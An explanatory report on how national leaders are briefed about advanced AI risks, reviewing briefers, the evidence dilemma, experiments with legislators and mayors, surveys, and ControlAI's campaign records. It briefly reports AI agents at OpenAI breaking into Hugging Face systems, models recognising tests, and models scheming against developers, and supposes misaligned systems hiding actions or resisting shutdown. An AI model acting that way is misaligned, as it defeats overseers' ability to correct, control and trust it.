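# Briefing National Leaders on Advanced AI Risks

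## What leaders are told about AI risk, and who tells them

A briefing is a meeting, document, lecture or demonstration meant to inform an official or politician before a decision. National leaders now receive many briefings about advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones that developers aim to build. On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who direct the AI Security Institute (AISI), addressed one to the British prime minister, their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the government body that tests advanced models and advises ministers. The next day Burnham read a committee of MPs the directors' conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s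 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors had added that they remained "highly uncertain".

Briefings like this one matter if they change what leaders believe or do. To judge whether they do, readers need to know what the briefers claim, how they came to know it, and what they stand to gain.

### The risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the science, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Developers train a network of adjustable connections on enormous numbers of examples instead of writing rules line by line. The training procedure finds patterns that nobody specified, so developers cannot fully predict how a finished model will behave and have to test it.

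Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI. Leaders hear most about cyberattacks, for which there is the most evidence. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling every five months or less. It is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

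The case for biological risk rests on a weaker claim. Models can supply laboratory instructions and details about pathogens at an expert's level. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. Those tests did not show that the models can do this, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how far material obstacles would still stop someone who had the instructions.

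Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It could happen without anyone intending it, but it would require three things together: a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that allows it to. The propensity is probably the hardest for newcomers to believe, but a small experiment helps explain it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal its developers never chose, and its performance during training didn't reveal this. Researchers call such a system misaligned. A far more capable system with a mistaken goal might conceal its actions or resist shutdown, because correction would interfere with that goal.

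Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch problems in time. Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 he and his colleagues judged that current systems were not capable enough to pose the risk. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

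The UN panel uses "loss of control" for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, while Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach arguably meets the panel's definition, but it does not meet the stricter one because people stopped it. A minister who hears that loss of control has already happened should ask which definition the speaker is using.

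Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own more capable successors. Campaigners describe it as "AI that can build itself", as in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Companies already do this in part by using AI to help build their next models, and AISI's directors told Burnham that this trend was accelerating. They worry about the version with no human involvement, which they thought had "come a lot closer in recent months". The subject takes up so much of recent briefings because, if AI speeds up AI research, every other danger on the list could arrive before a legislature can respond.

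### Who does the briefing

Heads of government learn much of what they know through staff. Intelligence officers assess threats, and civil servants turn the assessments into advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. People in these jobs see what adversaries are attempting and what victims report, but they are less well placed to see what AI companies will release next. They also work for the person they are briefing. An agency that exists to defend against attacks will tend to describe AI risk in terms of attacks.

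The AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, tests leading systems before companies release them and tells policymakers in Britain and allied governments what it finds. In April 2026 ministers wrote to business leaders about AI-driven cyber risks. AISI had found the model Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than anything it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

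No other part of government has this kind of first-hand knowledge, but testers depend on cooperation from companies that have reasons to withhold important information. Models are also increasingly able to tell a test from real use, so a clean result may come from a model that recognised the test. Ministers announced in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. A busy reader could easily have taken this to describe how the models behave outside the tests as well. AISI also faces opposing pressures. It sits inside the department for science, innovation and technology, whose ministers also want AI to bring growth, but its budget depends on those ministers continuing to think the danger is serious. It is hard to say which pressure is stronger.

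Scientific panels draw on a wide range of experts. More than 100 contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people from every region to serve in a personal capacity on its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Panels matter most to governments with no testers of their own. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. However, panels are slow, and their mandates keep them from recommending policies, so others supply the recommendations. When the UN panel published in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), which a listener could mistake for the scientists' own advice.

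Company executives know the most, including about unreleased models, internal incidents and spending plans, and have the most money at stake. Burnham spoke with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on AISI's letter. Executives' commercial interest can bias what they say in either direction. They may play down a danger to ward off regulation, or play it up because a dangerous product is also a powerful one and because strict rules can burden smaller rivals more. A leader therefore cannot correct for the bias simply by believing executives a bit less or a bit more. It is more useful to ask for evidence that outsiders can check.

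Campaigners' aims are easier to identify because they state the policy they want. They work largely from published research. When world leaders spoke about AI at the UN in September 2026, Anthony Aguirre responded on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Statement* (2026), welcoming the calls for pacing and coordination and asking for practical solutions to follow.

Policy research groups often take more care to set out rival opinions. The Federation of American Scientists published *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a booklet for American policymakers by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, to accompany a joint report with the Future of Life Institute. The booklet describes three camps. One thinks AI is mostly hype. Another expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The third sees a powerful but "normal" technology that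 firms, armies and bureaucracies will absorb over decades. Given the same facts about cyberattacks, the first camp sees an overrated threat, the second an urgent one and the third a manageable one. So a leader who doesn't know which camp a briefer belongs to will have trouble weighing the advice.

Exercises give officials an experience instead of an argument. Participants act out a crisis or red-team an AI system, which means trying to break it themselves. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI, discusses red-teaming as one way to prepare officials. An exercise can make a remote danger vivid in an afternoon. But whoever writes the scenario has to decide what the AI can do, which is often what experts dispute.

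Finally, governments brief each other. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Leaders also meet, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) records its participants' commitment, following discussions, to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. A foreign leader will seldom bring new technical evidence but can say what another government is prepared to do, which no scientist can. National advantage influences what leaders tell each other. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, so most other countries give up little when they ask for limits.

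These channels overlap. Bengio leads both of the scientific efforts above. AISI staff serve in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among its reviewers. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited that report in a letter to Parliament about AISI. Jade Leung has been AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. None of this is improper, and in a small field it may be unavoidable, but several people who give a minister the same warning may all be relying on the same evidence.

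### The evidence dilemma

Whoever briefs them, leaders face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early must rely on limited evidence and may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed.

A report can be out of date by the time a minister reads it, even if nobody has been careless. Bengio and colleagues drew on research published before December 2025, so a minister who opened their report in September 2026 was reading about systems at least nine months old. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it grows about three and a half times in nine months.

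Leaders hear more than one version of the dilemma. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that policymakers need evidence to decide, but that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late. This version leaves out the drawbacks of acting too soon, so it comes closer to an argument for haste. Bengio and colleagues consider the drawbacks of acting too soon and of acting too late.

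Which harm is larger depends on what can be undone. Parliament can repeal a testing requirement that proves useless, but nobody can recall an engineered pathogen. This favours acting early even when the danger is fairly improbable. Opponents of early action reply that bad rules are harder to repeal than they look, because institutions and companies build around them. Those who regard AI as a normal technology would add that adoption takes decades, so there is time to learn. A technical briefing can help with the part of this disagreement that is about AI, but not with the part about how well governments correct their mistakes.

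The Federation of American Scientists' booklet suggests two questions that can help a leader with the dilemma: what evidence would change the briefer's mind, and will it arrive while there is still time to act? Reddie and his co-authors also want governments to choose a few indicators in advance, such as how long AI systems can work alone, and tie them to decisions. Someone must still set the thresholds on thin evidence, but it is usually better to do that before an emergency than during one.

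### From access to agreement

A briefing can succeed at one step and fail at the next, so it helps to assess six steps separately.

1. Access: the briefer gets the leader's attention, in person or on paper.
2. Understanding: the leader can state the claim correctly, including how uncertain it is.
3. Belief: the leader thinks the claim true, or likely enough to matter.
4. Public stance: the leader does something on the record, such as signing a statement or speaking in a debate, that shows what he or she is willing to be seen to believe.
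5. National policy: the government passes a law, spends money or sets up a body that it otherwise would not have.
6. International agreement: governments commit themselves to common rules.

A leader can hear from experts on AI risk and still not understand it. Experts who understand loss of control well disagree about it, so there is no reason to expect a minister who understands it to take any particular side.

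The link between belief and public stance is even weaker. A legislator may be privately alarmed but keep quiet because party leaders disapprove. Another may sign a statement without much conviction because signing carries little risk and allies have signed. A signature is therefore fairly good evidence of what a politician considers safe to say, but weaker evidence of what they believe.

The later steps depend on people who were not at the briefing. In September 2026, 22 leaders and foreign ministers, including those of Canada, Germany and the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They cited warnings from scientists and executives, and called for mandatory testing before release and for governments to explore a new international institution. Their public position is clear, but it obliges no company to test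 anything until governments legislate. The published list had no signatory from the United States or China, which by the UN panel's figures hold 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. A briefer could persuade every leader on that list and still be far from an agreement that covers the companies building the systems.

The steps need not come in order, either. A government may fund a testing institute mainly to attract industry, and its ministers may later come to believe in the danger from reading what the institute sends them.

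### What could count as evidence

Researchers have several ways to test whether briefings move leaders along this chain, but each covers only part of it. In an experiment, they give information to a randomly chosen group of officials and withhold it from others, so the information very likely caused any later difference in belief. But the treatment is usually short, participants face no consequences for their answers, and heads of government do not enrol. Surveys reach more people and show what officials think at a given moment, but not why.

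Campaign records cover real political decisions. An organisation can use them to calculate its conversion rate, the share of the politicians it briefed who then signed its statement. This rate is subject to a selection effect, because politicians who agree to a meeting about AI risk probably differ from those who decline, and some would have signed anyway. Crisis exercises let an observer watch officials make decisions under pressure, but the scenarios are invented.

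Comparisons of leaders test whether those with technical training (a degree or career in science, engineering, mathematics, medicine or computing) respond differently from the rest. There are few national leaders to compare, and a chemist and a lawyer who govern different countries differ in many ways besides their degrees.

Only case histories follow a briefing from the leader's desk to a law or treaty, but other events happen at the same time, which makes the briefing's effect hard to isolate. In the week before Burnham quoted AISI's letter, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and he told the MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The public record doesn't show how much of his alarm came from the letter and how much from the attack.

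## Experiments and surveys with officials and legislators

Nobody knows how alarmed Burnham would have been if AISI's directors had never written to him. Researchers can answer that kind of question with randomised experiments, at least for less senior politicians, and have run them on veterans' bills, early childhood programmes and tax collection. These topics are not much like advanced AI, but the results give a rough idea of how much a briefing can achieve in good conditions.

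### Briefings in a state legislature

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, describes experiments he ran as an intern in an unnamed American state legislature whose members were part-time and had little staff. He worked for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators, and studied sixteen bills on veterans' affairs. He briefed each of 76 legislators on four of the bills, drawn at random for that legislator, using a short written report on each bill that set out the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the credit limit on a public scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

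All 76 agreed to meet him, so he largely avoided the selection effect that affects campaign records. He then looked at which bills each legislator cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support.

Zelizer's study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills, or 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. Zelizer assigned the legislator a briefing on the bill in 304 of those pairs, and legislators cosponsored the bill in 41 of them (13.5%). In the other 912 pairs, legislators cosponsored the bill in 74 (8.1%). The difference is 5.4 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a true effect of about 1 to 10 points.

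Zelizer correctly describes this as a relative increase of over 60%. Without the briefings, about 25 of those 304 pairs (8.1%) would have ended in cosponsorship, so the briefings produced about 16 extra signatures, or one for every 19 briefings. Each meeting covered four bills, which makes roughly one extra signature for every five meetings. Most briefings had no visible result, because the legislator either would have signed regardless or did not sign at all.

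This calculation needs both percentages. The conversion rate of a campaign group such as ControlAI corresponds only to the 13.5%. Without a comparison figure like the 8.1%, nobody can tell how many of the signatures resulted from the briefings.

The effect of Zelizer's briefings was 5.8 points for bills that reached the floor and 5.2 points for the rest. If the briefings had only reminded legislators that the bills existed, the effect should have been smaller for bills that reached the floor, since everyone hears about those eventually. One of the sixteen bills had a serious drafting mistake, which his briefings criticised. The sponsor later corrected it, and 93% of the legislators who had heard no briefing on that bill voted for it. Support was about 17 points lower among those who had. Zelizer finds this reassuring, because it suggests that legislators care about a bill's quality. It is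 also slightly worrying, because the briefed legislators were less supportive even though the mistake had been corrected before they voted. He cautions that this is a single bill, which he picked out after the fact.

The briefings mainly increased cosponsorship among legislators who already tended to back the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators who backed those bills at an average rate, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, but it made little difference among those who seldom backed them. This pattern is less certain when Zelizer uses only records from before the experiment. He concludes that information helped legislators act on leanings they already had, which pushed them further apart.

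Zelizer repeated the experiment the following year with 81 legislators, this time to see whether information spreads. Many members shared an office suite, and across the two years, having a briefed officemate had nearly 80% of the effect of receiving a briefing directly. An advocate from a veterans' interest group gave some of the second year's briefings, and these seem to have had very little effect. This is discouraging for campaigners, though it comes from one advocate in one legislature.

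Group discussion produced a different pattern in another experiment, in which a bipartisan caucus of first-term members chose bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Support for those bills rose, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer suggests that legislators are normally less favorable to the other party's bills because they are unsure what is in them, and that discussion reduces that uncertainty. If he is right, a briefer who wants support from both parties may do better with a bipartisan group than with a series of private meetings.

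### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

Cosponsoring a bill is a public stance that requires little of a legislator. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) went further and examined how information affected what governments did one or two years later. The study worked with Brazilian mayors, who resemble heads of government in that voters elect them directly and they have considerable personal power over local policy.

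At a 2016 convention for incoming mayors, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter went through trials from several countries showing that such letters work. Another 937 mayors received no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their town was sending reminders. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32% were sending them. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

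However, only 37.9% of the invited mayors (about 334) attended, so the session probably led about 33 towns to adopt a policy they otherwise would not have. Averaged over all 881 invited mayors, the effect is just under 4 percentage points. Anyone who can invite leaders but not compel them to attend is likely to see an effect closer to 4 points than to 10. The mayors who attended were also younger and more often college-educated than those who didn't, so it is hard to say how the session would have affected the absentees.

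It is also unclear which part of the session influenced the mayors. Some may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, although a third of the towns without invitations were already using them. The session may have made tax collection seem more urgent, but then we would expect mayors to have adopted other measures too, and Hjort and colleagues saw no increase in a common alternative, financial rewards for paying. They concede that a recommendation from the same people with no research behind it might have worked as well. That would be awkward for anyone briefing a minister, because it would mean the mayors were persuaded by their trust in the presenters rather than by the evidence.

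In a separate experiment on beliefs, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Most then saw the result of a real trial and estimated again. On average, their new estimate gave about two-thirds weight to their first estimate and one-third to the trial. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read that a trial had found 0.1 would typically move to about 0.3.

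Is a third too little? In the simplest theory of learning, the answer depends on how uncertain the new evidence is compared with the old belief:

weight on the trial = variance of own belief ÷ (variance of own belief + variance of the trial)

The formula gives one-third when the trial's variance is twice that of the official's own belief. Taken literally, this means officials treated a randomised trial as less reliable than their own beliefs. That may have been sensible, because the trials came from Jamaica, Colombia and the United States and the question was about a town in Brazil. Hjort and colleagues did not measure how sure the officials were, so they do not say whether the average response was too weak or too strong.

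Officials recognised that bigger trials are better evidence, but they didn't realise how much better. The Colombian trial had 1,420 participants and the Jamaican one had 130. If a trial's precision depends only on its sample size, the weight officials put on the trial relative to their own belief should have been about 11 times as high for Colombia as for Jamaica. It was 1.8 times as high. Hjort and colleagues note that Vivalt and Coville had already found something similar among people at a World Bank workshop, who gave a hypothetical study a median weight of one-half and paid too little attention to its precision.

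Responses also varied widely around the averages. About 28% of the officials did not change their estimates, and 15% moved them away from the trial's result. Rounding probably inflates both figures, because the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1.

### Motivated reasoning

Evidence may also fail to move a politician because of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence by whether it suits what one already thinks or wants. For example, two ministers might read the same AISI test result. One has promised to attract AI companies and immediately asks how realistic the test was. The other has distrusted those companies for years and doesn't think to ask. Both may feel they are being careful. Christensen and Moynihan describe a common form, in which people play down information that doesn't support the conclusion they are politically motivated to reach.

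Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, used randomised survey experiments to test how 954 Danish politicians respond to evidence. As the researchers expected, politicians rejected evidence that contradicted their attitudes. The researchers also expected a larger amount of evidence to overcome this resistance, but politicians who received more evidence held to their attitudes more firmly, as Dahlmann and Petersen report in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. According to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, the pattern was the same in all three cases that the team tested, and voters behaved in largely the same way. However, *Motivated reasoning and policy information* finds that politicians resist attempts to correct the bias more than the general public does.

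Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish study's co-authors, think evidence eventually influences politicians, even though these results alone would suggest that briefing a sceptical minister is useless or even harmful. They expect no short-term effect, but they argue that few politicians (at least in Denmark) can ignore unambiguous evidence for years and stay credible enough to win elections. Their example is climate change. It offers less reassurance about AI, because the evidence on loss of control is still ambiguous and many of those worried about it doubt that there are years to spare.

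In Brazil, by contrast, Hjort and colleagues found no evidence that officials gave more weight to findings that confirmed their view, or more weight to good news about the programme than to bad, though their estimates are imprecise. If anything, officials gave confirming results slightly less weight.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams studied different kinds of belief. Mayors were guessing about test scores, and no party has a position on whether the right number is 0.2 or 0.4. The Danish team tested political attitudes, which a politician may have defended in public and won votes with. If so, politicians can learn about a question until it becomes part of their politics. It therefore matters whether AI has already become part of their politics, and surveys of officials offer some evidence on that.

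### What local officials think about AI

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to elected officials in American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The polling organisation CivicPulse drew random samples of officials and obtained 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Because the samples were separate, the results show changes in the group but not in any individual's views. Officials who answered may also differ from those who did not.

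Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, increasing from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Sampling error alone could hardly explain an 18-point rise with samples this size. A change in the sample's party makeup doesn't explain it either, because the 2023 sample contained more Republicans, who were less supportive of regulation.

No one had briefed these officials as part of the study. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences, but the obvious candidate is ChatGPT and the attention that followed it. If a campaign group had spent that year briefing local officials and had compared opinion before and after, it would have seen an 18-point rise and might well have claimed credit for it, even if its briefings had achieved nothing. Zelizer's randomised briefings moved cosponsorship by about 5 points. The two figures measure different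 things, but they suggest that events can easily obscure the effect of a briefing.

The officials' expectations about specific effects of AI changed much less, and Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two years. In both years combined, 83% thought AI would increase surveillance, 69% thought it would increase misinformation and 53% thought it would weaken American democracy. Yet officials seem to have become more worried about AI in general. In 2022, 37% thought its effect on the country up to 2100 would be positive and 35% thought it would be negative. In 2023, the figures were 22% and 55%.

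AI had become a partly partisan issue by 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed about what governments should do. Republicans were less favourable to rules on the safety of deployed systems, audits of hiring software and most of the other policies on the list. If that still holds, a briefer can expect both parties to listen to a description of the danger but to disagree about the recommendations.

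More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did. This suggests an opportunity for briefings, but many officials had little reason to accept one, because 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

The survey has two serious limits here. Its later wave is more than three years old, a very long time in AI, and the survey included no questions about loss of control or human extinction. The closest question was about great-power war, which 56% of respondents thought AI would make more likely. An official who supported regulation in 2023 may have been thinking of facial recognition or job losses, and may never have heard the argument that an AI system could escape human control.

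Hatz and colleagues included a small experiment. Before asking about AI's effects up to 2100, they told a random part of the sample to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive then. This group's answers were 0.12 points more positive about AI on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. We can learn little about briefings from this, because the prompt contained no information about AI. An experiment on AI risk briefings would have to give officials information about the risk, which neither this prompt nor the trials on veterans' bills and with mayors did.

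### What state committees write about AI

Unlike survey answers, committee reports record what officials chose to write down after months of hearing from advisers. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees on AI and that 18 of these had published reports, dated from 2020 to 2025. The researchers scored each report's coverage of AI's benefits in nine areas of life, such as health and education, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a proper discussion. They scored coverage of risks in the same way.

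The highest possible total for an area across the 18 reports is 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. The committees found benefits but no risks in agriculture. Overall, benefits scored much higher than risks.

Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue based on 65 documents from the research literature.

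| Risk | Share of committee reports mentioning it | Share of research documents mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 50% | 17% |

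(For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the paper gives 13% in its text and 16% in its table.) The committees wrote about biased and opaque systems more often than the researchers did, but they left out loss of control. None of the 18 mentioned the possibility that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, which is central to the argument that Bengio and others have been making to national leaders.

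The comparison is a little unfair, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The repository consists of documents written to list risks, whereas eleven of the committees had economic growth among their aims. A committee might also believe in a risk but leave it out of its report. For example, a state committee might reasonably think that runaway AI is the federal government's responsibility. All of the reports came out before the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026, and a similar committee might write something different after it.

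Still, these officials had received briefings, often many of them. Connecticut's committee held seven meetings with more than 20 speakers. New Jersey's drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. In its report, the New Jersey committee warned the state not to wait to adopt AI, arguing that the learning curve was too steep to allow delay. The companies may have influenced this advice, but a state eager for AI investment would also tend to invite AI companies and write a favorable report, whatever they told it. Separating these explanations would require random assignment like Zelizer's, which governors are unlikely to allow.

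### How far the experiments carry over

Estimating how a briefing on AI risk affects a national leader therefore requires extrapolating from experiments on scholarships and tax letters. Some differences between those experiments and such a briefing suggest that the results overstate its likely effect, though at least one may mean they understate it.

Researchers have tested reminder letters in several countries, and in Peru the letters raised tax compliance by 10%. A mayor who doubts this can test the letters locally, but nobody can run a trial of losing control of a superintelligence. Under the formula above, people should give less weight to more uncertain evidence, so a sensible leader should be swayed less by evidence about loss of control than by evidence about tax letters. But under the same formula, people with no settled view should be swayed more, and a leader who has never thought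 about the subject has no settled view. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. If national leaders are as insensitive to the strength of evidence as the Brazilian officials were, there is also a danger that one striking incident will count for nearly as much with them as a review of the whole field.

Briefings on AI risk are also likely to face more opposition than the ones Zelizer studied. The state where he worked had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs some years before, so legislators heard little about the subject apart from the briefings. A minister who is briefed on AI risk may well hear from an AI company the same day, and motivated reasoning is easier when somebody else supplies the counter-arguments. Zelizer himself doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position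 on Obamacare. Positions on AI regulation are probably not yet that entrenched, but the issue is becoming more like Obamacare and less like scholarships for trainee officers.

The drawbacks of acting matter even more. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, simple and politically harmless. Mandatory testing before release would impose costs on some of the richest companies in the world, and a slowdown might hand an advantage to a rival country. Even if a briefing changed a leader's beliefs about AI as easily as the trials changed beliefs about early childhood programmes, policy could stay the same. In the American survey, the parties differed little on AI's effects but widely on regulation, which is what one would expect if changing beliefs were easier than securing action.

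Finally, heads of government hear more than mayors and state legislators do. The mayors lacked information, and Hjort and colleagues think that unfamiliar sources, foreign languages and academic prose kept it from them. A British prime minister has AISI and the intelligence agencies, and can get Dario Amodei on the phone. An extra briefing is worth less to someone who has already had several. Even in Brazil, officials gave the second trial they saw about 30% less weight than the first. Zelizer's results point the other way, since being briefed and having a briefed officemate had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps hearing something again from a colleague is more persuasive than reading another study. If so, the people around a leader may be a better audience than the leader. In Brazil, the session also changed the beliefs of the mayors' tax officials,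 who had not attended it.

An experiment that measured each head of government once would have too few participants to reliably detect a small difference between groups. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 8.1% and 13.5% requires about 500 people in each group, and the United Nations has only 193 member states.

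## Records of campaigns that brief legislators

Campaign groups have briefed hundreds of politicians about advanced AI, so small samples are less of a problem in their records, which also show politicians making real choices. But the records lack a comparison group. The fullest ones come from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's staff and allies wrote most of these, though readers can check some of the claims against Parliament's records.

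### From a cold email to an amendment

ControlAI's method in Britain has five steps: cold contact, briefing, a request to sign a statement, public statements by those who signed, and action in Parliament.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how García Martínez, the adviser who leads this work, began with no contacts in Westminster. She first looked for members with an interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to members with no known interest worked better than she expected. She followed up repeatedly when nobody replied, and tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague to see next. Many members accepted because they had no other way to learn about the subject. An MP typically has three to five staff, mostly busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she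 met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

The request comes after the briefing. The statement has three short paragraphs. According to the first, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second contains praise for specialised AI and a warning that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third is a request that the government keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

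ControlAI wants politicians to take a public stance because they are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. García Martínez therefore discounts compliments and looks for actions, such as a signature or an introduction to a colleague. A signature also shows other members that they would not be the first to sign.

The last two steps depend on the politicians. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that in December 2025 MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In January 2026 members of the House of Lords raised the threat in two debates, one specifically about an international moratorium. MPs also tabled an amendment, NC12, which would have let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency.

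### What ControlAI tells politicians

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and hands the politician the list of people who signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If she opened by asserting that AI could kill everyone, the listener would ask how, and she feels she lacks the standing to answer convincingly. She explains what worries the signatories after the politician has read their names.

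The explanation starts with how developers train AI systems instead of programming their abilities directly, which ControlAI shortens to "grown, not built". Companies are meanwhile making these systems more autonomous. She cites an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, in which models schemed against their developers. Simple phrases matter because politicians who sign will later have to defend the decision in their own words.

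She then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load before anyone drives over it. She argues that AI is comparably risky and should face a comparable rule. As she points out, an opponent must argue either that the rules for bridges are excessive or that AI is not much like a bridge. The second reply is stronger than her account suggests, because engineers know what load a bridge must bear, but there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligence would stay under control. ControlAI would say this is a reason not to build one.

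She also brings press cuttings, which members often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned. In the poll, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

The objections are fairly predictable:

- Company chiefs exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She replies that Bengio and Hinton say the same, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak out.
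- Today's AI is unimpressive. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". She finds this hard to answer with argument and uses examples of worrying behaviour instead.
- Governments could not even control social media, so they have no hope with AI. She agrees about social media and says this is why they should act before the technology is released.
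- A company's board would stop anything really dangerous. She asks whether boards always prevent harm.
- A machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. She explains that it need only work out that its developer's plan doesn't serve its own goal.

The first answer shows that some of the warnings come from people without a financial stake, but the warnings could still be wrong. Many experts think they are, and a politician who sees only the list of signatories won't hear from those experts.

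### How many signed

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the Lords 35%. Another 22% came from the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The totals for May 2026 come from an assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. By 5 May, 125 legislators had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Its conversion rate was about 48.5%, counting only politicians who did not already support the campaign when the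 meeting began.

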